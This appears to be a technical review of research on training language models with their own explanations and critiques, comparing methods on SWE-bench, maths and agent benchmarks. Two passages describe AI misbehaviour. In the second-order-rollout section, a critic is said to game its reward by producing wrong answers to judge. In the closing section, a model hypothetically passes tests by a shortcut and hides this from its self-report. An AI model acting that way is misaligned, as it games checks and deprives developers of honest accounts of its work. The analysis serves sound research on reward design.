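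Light and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 767 tasks and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software problems with tests that check the fix. They also trained the same model with other methods, including their own adaptation of ERL.

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 44.2% |
| ERL, adapted | 45.6% |
| Imitation of its own attempts, unfiltered | 47.0% |
| GRPO | 48.0% |
| Explanations only | 49.2% |

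The explanation-based method scored highest, but its lead was small, at six problems out of 500 over GRPO and 18 over ERL. Training the model to imitate its own attempts, including failed ones, gave more than half as much improvement (third row), so some of the gain may have little to do with what the explanations say.

The comparison with ERL also doesn't test the original method, because Light and colleagues' version, as they describe it, doesn't reinforce first attempts and has no memory. They give no compute figures for it. They suspect that ERL performs worse because it trains the model on attempts written with the help of a reflection, which the model would have been less likely to write without one. This is compatible with Ge and colleagues' finding that removing the lesson is better than keeping it, since both ways of training on such attempts could be worse than training on text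 the model would write unaided.

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems, explanation training solved 29.0% and GRPO 25.3%, up from 23.9%. (The abstract gives 26.8% for explanation training, but the count of 212 solved problems supports the higher figure.)

Explanation training was also much faster. On the same eight GPUs, it reached 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified after 1.3 hours, while GRPO took 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%. With a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, explanation training reached 58.8% after 1.9 hours, while GRPO reached 55.8% after 5.3 hours. But success during training peaked early, after about 18 updates, and then declined, possibly because the model's explanations of familiar tasks became repetitive.

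The abstract describes the method as working without a verifier, but that claim needs qualification. In the main run, the model read the official test results before writing its explanations. A second run without them solved the same number of problems, 246, so they seem unnecessary, although the agent could still see the output of any tests it had run itself. Light and colleagues had also restricted the training set to tasks on which the original model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and selecting those tasks requires a verifier.

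The researchers argue that explanations can teach a model to solve tasks it has never solved. In each of two experiments, they trained the model on a single task that it had failed in all 64 attempts. After 40 updates, it succeeded in 1.75% of attempts at one task and 3.29% at the other. This evidence is weak, because a model that already had a 1.75% chance of success would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time. The result on a third task is more convincing, because the success rate rose from 2 in 64 (about 3%) to about 12%.

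Learning to explain may change what a model does by helping it tell good decisions from bad ones within an attempt, whereas GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit. Light and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra label each step in 254 recorded attempts as correct or incorrect. After ten updates on explanations, the trained model had become more likely to repeat 32% of the correct steps and 21% of the incorrect ones. With GRPO, the figures were 44% and 45%.

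The content of the explanations also had some effect. In another run, the prompt was to explain how a successful attempt could have been more direct. The agent's later attempts became about 12% shorter, although the training did not penalise length. Its success rate on the training tasks was slightly lower, at 58.4% against 61.6%. The method does not check whether an explanation is true, and Light and colleagues warn that it could reinforce mistaken ones.

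## Is the critique itself worth training on?

Light and colleagues trained an agent only on explanations of its own attempts. Constitutional AI instead discards the critiques and trains on the revisions, and Bai and colleagues found that large models revised about as well without critiques. A developer who trains on critiques may want a better critic, or a model that gives better answers without criticising anything.

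### Recognising a flaw and stating it

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques, mainly to help people check the models' work. The models summarised one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and learned to write critiques from human-written examples. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game.

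People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who worked alone. The increase was also 50% for errors that human writers had planted in some summaries to mislead the reader.

Saunders and colleagues also trained the models to judge whether a summary had any flaws. One model learned every task, so any knowledge it used to judge a summary should also have been available when it criticised one. They then compared how well models recognised flawed answers with how well they stated the flaws. They found no clear evidence that the gap between the two narrowed as models improved, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in their critiques.

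Some of this gap may be harmless. A correct "yes" can come from a vague cue, such as a summary that seems too short, while a critique has to name something specific. But the gap matters for training, because a model that learns from its own critiques gets no examples of the faults it detected but didn't state.

### Making critiques to train on

Human critiques are expensive, and models tend to approve whatever they critique. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this "rubber-stamping" in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*. To counter it, they have the model read a correct solution before it critiques another one.

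The dataset contains 665,000 solutions to maths problems, half of them wrong. The solutions come from seven models, and only problems with at least one right and one wrong solution were kept. For each solution, Qwen2.5-72B first reads a different one that is known to be right and notes the main concepts and likely pitfalls. It then checks the original solution step by step, stops at the first error, gives a verdict and writes a correction from that point on.

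The same model then judges the correction, this time without seeing the correct solution, and Tang and colleagues keep the critique only if the model finds no fault in the correction. About 51% of critiques passed this filter, ranging from 92% on GSM8K to 27% on olympiad problems. They fine-tuned Qwen on 170,000 of the critiques that passed, half of them critiques of correct solutions. The training prompt contains only the problem and the solution to criticise, so the model has to learn to find errors without a reference solution.

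The filter looks weak in theory. Qwen needed to see the correct solution earlier because it approves wrong ones without it, yet the filter has Qwen judge corrections without that solution. Comparing each correction's final answer with the known answer would have been a stricter check.

The table shows how often the model's correction was right, averaged over eight maths and science tests. It includes OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, for comparison.

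| Solutions to criticise | Before training | After training | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ones only | 39.7% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Right and wrong ones, balanced | 57.7% | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| The original Qwen model's own | 61.7% | 62.9% | 65.8% |

The last row, the one that matters for self-correction, has the smallest gain. Most of that gain comes from a single test, MMLU-STEM. The average of the other seven rose by only about 0.2 points, and accuracy on MATH fell from 83.6% to 82.5%. We also can't tell from these scores whether reviewing helped at all, because they don't include the accuracy of Qwen's solutions before any critique.

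The training data was better when Qwen read a correct solution before writing its critiques. Averaged over the three rows, training on those critiques raised accuracy from 53.0% to 58.3%, compared with about 55.1% for critiques written without the solution. Tang and colleagues also tried planting errors in correct solutions and having the model find them. Accuracy after that training was 49.0%, worse than with no training, because the planted errors were mostly simple arithmetic slips or mixed-up variables. Silver and colleagues had a similar worry about the errors they inserted. The filter mattered less. In a smaller run with 10,000 examples, leaving it out lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, though it lowered the score on a test of locating errors by 3 points.

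### Does learning to criticise improve first answers?

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models only to criticise given answers (x, y₀ → c), then tested them on ordinary problem solving without critiques.

Their data came from 50,000 questions and answers that earlier researchers had gathered from educational websites, and many of the answers were wrong. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer, ending in a verdict. For instance, one answer says that mitosis helps to produce eggs and sperm, and the critique explains that meiosis does this. For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the same models to imitate the original answers, answers that GPT-4o had approved, or GPT-4o's own answers to the same questions. The table shows average accuracy on six maths tests.

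| Training | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Original answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Answers GPT-4o approved | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

Training on critiques beat the best imitation result by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points. A stronger teacher can't explain the difference, because GPT-4o wrote the texts in both of the last two rows.

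Wang and colleagues ran further controls on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Critiques are usually longer than answers, so they trained the model on critiques about as long as ordinary answers, and it still reached 55.2%. When the criticised answers came from Qwen2.5-Math itself, it reached 55.1%. With critiques by the weaker GPT-4o-mini, it reached 52.0%, still slightly better than imitating the stronger GPT-4o's answers. The critiques didn't have to be very accurate either. About 20% of the 50 that Wang and colleagues read contained mistakes, such as faulting a correct step or missing an error.

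But the comparison with imitation is weaker than it looks. Training on GPT-4o's answers slightly lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average score, so those answers were poor training data for that model. On MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 80.2% after training on the 50,000 critiques, no higher than Ma and colleagues had reached with 3,111 long solutions written by a reasoning model. Critiques may therefore be better training targets than short answers, but no better than long, well-reasoned ones.

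The training didn't produce a model that could correct itself. Wang and colleagues let the trained model criticise its own solution and start again, up to eight times, until it approved one. This scored 77.9% on MATH, against 78.8% for answering once with the same sampling settings. In one example, the problem was to count the possible pairs of one bowl and one glass, given four of each. The model once approved an answer of 1 and once rejected the right answer, 16.

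Lu and colleagues had seen nearly the reverse with Vicuna-7B, where adding critiques to the training data hardly changed first answers but made self-revision useful. Only Vicuna learned to use its critiques, possibly because Lu and colleagues, unlike Wang and colleagues, also trained their model to revise using a critique.

### Rewarding a critic

Training on finished critiques requires good ones, but reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the critiques a model writes. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Critique-RL* that an obvious score, whether the revision that follows is right, isn't enough on its own.

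In their set-up, one model, the actor, answers and revises, and another, the critic, writes the critique in between. Both start from the same base model, but only the critic learns during reinforcement learning. Xi and colleagues first tried three rewards:

- whether the revision is right
- whether the revision is right, minus whether the first answer was right
- 1 for a wrong answer made right, 0.2 for a right answer kept right, and 0 otherwise

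The first two made critics too cautious, so the actor kept most of its answers, including wrong ones. The third made them too aggressive, and the actor abandoned more of its right answers.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the critic thinks an answer is wrong with probability *q*. If it approves, assume that the answer stays and the expected reward is 1 − *q*. If it objects, the actor fixes a wrong answer with probability *f* and spoils a right one with probability *b*, so the expected reward is *qf* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*). Objecting pays only if

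*qf* > (1 − *q*)*b*.

When the actor rarely fixes wrong answers, *f* is small and approving is the safer choice even for answers that are probably wrong. The second reward doesn't change which choice is better, because the critic can't affect the first answer and so the amount subtracted is fixed. The third reward counts a fix five times as much as a preserved answer. The condition becomes *qf* > 0.2(1 − *q*)*b*, so objecting is the better choice much more often.

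None of these rewards asks whether the critic's verdict is true. During training, critics became better at judging either right answers or wrong ones and worse at judging the other kind. Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. The first ignores the revision and gives a reward of 1 when the critic's verdict on the first answer is correct. The second maximises the average of

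r_refine + β₁ r_dis − β₂ KL,

where r_refine is 1 if the revision is right, r_dis is the verdict reward from the first stage, and the KL term keeps the critic close to the one that the first stage produced. They set β₁ to 0.2.

The table shows results on MATH for Qwen2.5-3B, which plays both roles.

| Training of the critic | Correct verdicts | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | 36.9% |
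| Imitation of critiques | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on the revision only | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| First stage only | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| Second stage only | 79.7% | 47.6% |
| Both stages | 82.8% | 48.6% |

Compared with imitation, the first stage improved the verdicts by 12 points but the revised answers by less than 2. A correct verdict doesn't help much if the actor can't act on it. The second stage alone achieved most of the full gain, presumably because its reward already includes the verdict. Rewarding correct verdicts therefore matters more than doing so in two stages, which adds another point.

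With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method raised accuracy from 45.7% to 58.4%. On AQuA, a multiple-choice maths dataset, critics trained by imitation lowered both models' scores, while critics trained with both stages raised them. The method also used computation well, since on MATH, voting over answers that had gone through one round of criticism beat voting over three times as many independent answers.

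Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, use one model to solve a problem, criticise its solution and then write several corrections. The reward for the critique is the share of those corrections that are right, minus 1 if hand-written rules detect a made-up claim in the critique.

Bao and colleagues generate fresh solutions throughout training because a critic can fall behind the model it criticises. In a test with three rounds of ordinary fine-tuning, the third Qwen2.5-7B critic scored 32.5% on solutions from the second round but 24.8% on solutions from its own. They attribute this drop to distribution shift, which Kumar and colleagues also found, but part of it probably has a simpler cause. The errors in the third round's solutions may just have been harder to find, since all three critics did worst on those solutions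 and the third critic did better on them than the other two.

### Critiques or corrected actions?

An agent's mistakes suit this kind of training well, because a single wrong step can often be explained in a sentence or two. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared such explanations with corrected steps as training targets.

Their agents attempted tasks in WebShop and in τ²-Bench, where an agent handles customer requests for an airline and a retailer under written rules. Gemma 4 31B then reviewed every step and, for each wrong one, wrote a critique and a corrected action. In training, the agent reads its history, including the mistake, and a message that the last step was wrong. Its target is the corrected action, the critique, or the critique followed by the action. It also trains on the steps it got right, with a tenth of the weight. After training, the agent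 acts without being asked for a critique.

| Agent and task | Before | Corrected action | Critique | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, τ²-Bench | 24.5% | 37.0% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, τ²-Bench | 42.4% | 49.3% | 53.2% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, τ²-Bench | 65.1% | 67.0% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, τ²-Bench | 47.8% | 57.6% | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, WebShop | 43.1% | 55.9% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
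| Gemma 4 E4B, WebShop | 42.1% | 58.0% | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, WebShop | 53.1% | 57.9% | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, WebShop | 24.3% | 37.1% | 54.8% | 58.9% |

Critiques beat corrected actions in all eight rows, by an average of 5.0 points, or 3.1 without the last row. τ²-Bench has only 60 test tasks and WebShop has 100, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but it would be surprising if all eight were. The overall result agrees with Light and colleagues' results on software tasks.

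It's less clear why critiques work better. They are usually longer than actions, so they contribute more to the training loss, and the main comparison doesn't control for length the way *Critique Fine-Tuning* does. A critique can also reveal the right action. If the critique is that the agent cancelled a booking without checking who the customer was, the agent also learns to check first.

The critic also read the correct actions and the grading criteria, which the agent never saw. When Zeng and colleagues withheld this information, the success of the three smaller agents fell by 7.5 points on average. Detailed instructions about what counts as a mistake mattered much less. Tang and colleagues' critic likewise depended on a correct solution. Gemma 4 31B improved even though it was criticising its own attempts, so a critic that can see the answers may not need to be a stronger model than the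 agent.

Imitating the critic's own attempts at the tasks was less reliable. On WebShop, it left the three smaller agents with success rates of 15% to 19%, well below their starting rates. They had learned to keep searching, as the larger model does, but not when to stop and buy. On τ²-Bench, it worked slightly better than critiques for two of the three agents.

### Training answers and critiques together

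All the ordinary problem solving in *Critique Fine-Tuning* improved through text by GPT-4o. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, tested what critique training adds when a model learns mostly from its own attempts. (It first imitated 1,339 critiques by GPT-5, to learn the format.)

The model writes several answers to each maths problem, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. If some are right and others wrong, a program keeps one right and one wrong answer, and the model writes several critiques of each. A right answer gets a reward of 1, and a critique with a correct verdict gets 0.7. The same update then trains the model on both answering and critiquing. The table shows average accuracy on five maths tests, where the models answer without writing critiques.

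| Reinforcement learning on | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.1% | 13.3% | 41.6% |
| Critiques only | 13.3% | 21.7% | 48.3% |
| Answers only | 31.7% | 40.4% | 56.7% |
| Both | 33.9% | 43.2% | 59.3% |

Training on critiques improved first answers, as in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, but training on answers improved them far more. Training on both added only another two to three points over answers alone. The joint method uses the same problems but generates more text and learns more slowly, so a fairer test would have given the answers-only model the same amount of computation. Adding practice at answering also improved the model's critiques. The 7-billion-parameter model judged 78.6% of solutions correctly after joint training, compared with 73.8% after training on critiques alone.

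Wrong answers outnumber right ones early in training. When Yang and colleagues drew answers at random instead of balancing the two, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 74.9% on its verdicts and 57.3% on its answers.

When a model was trained only on critiques, and the answers it criticised were generated during training rather than taken from a fixed set, it ended up writing wrong answers and calling everything wrong. Yang and colleagues describe this as deliberate, since a wrong answer is easy to produce and makes the verdict easy. But the answers themselves earned no reward in this experiment, so the model's ability to answer may simply have decayed while it learned that "wrong" was usually the correct verdict.

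### Does the critique state the real fault?

A verdict is either right or wrong, so a critic that guesses will be right about half the time on balanced data. Yang and colleagues point out that many critiques therefore earn the full reward with faulty reasoning. Tang and colleagues saw something similar in their unfiltered data, where some critiques marked every step of a solution correct until the last, which they marked wrong because the answer didn't match the reference.

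One remedy is to reward a critique if the resulting revision is correct. Yang and colleagues added this reward to the one for the verdict, and both answers and verdicts improved. But this reward is still only an indirect measure of the critique's accuracy. If the critic solves the problem and includes the answer in its critique, the actor can copy it, and the critique earns the full reward even if it misdescribes the original mistake. Bao and colleagues' reward has the same flaw when their rules don't detect the false claim.

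It is more direct to check critiques against errors that people have located. In a second test, Tang and colleagues counted a critique of a wrong solution only if it found the first wrong step, as marked by people, and also led to a correct answer. Training raised the combined score for right and wrong solutions by 7 to 11 points on the four parts of the ProcessBench benchmark. On PRM800K, the score rose only from 23.7 to 24.6 out of 100. The trained model was better at locating errors in some kinds of solution but hardly better in others, which its verdicts alone wouldn't have shown.

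Penalising what a model reports about its own conduct can also teach it to hide problems. Suppose a model uses a shortcut to pass a program's tests without doing the job, and admits this in its self-critique. If the admission lowers its reward, the model may learn to leave it out, because that is easier than avoiding the shortcut.

The verdict rewards in *Critique-RL* and in Yang and colleagues' method avoid this trap because a critic gets the same reward for correctly reporting an error as for correctly approving an answer. This works only because an answer key shows which answers are wrong. When a model takes a shortcut that no program detects, its own account may be the only evidence, and a developer who penalises that account risks losing it.
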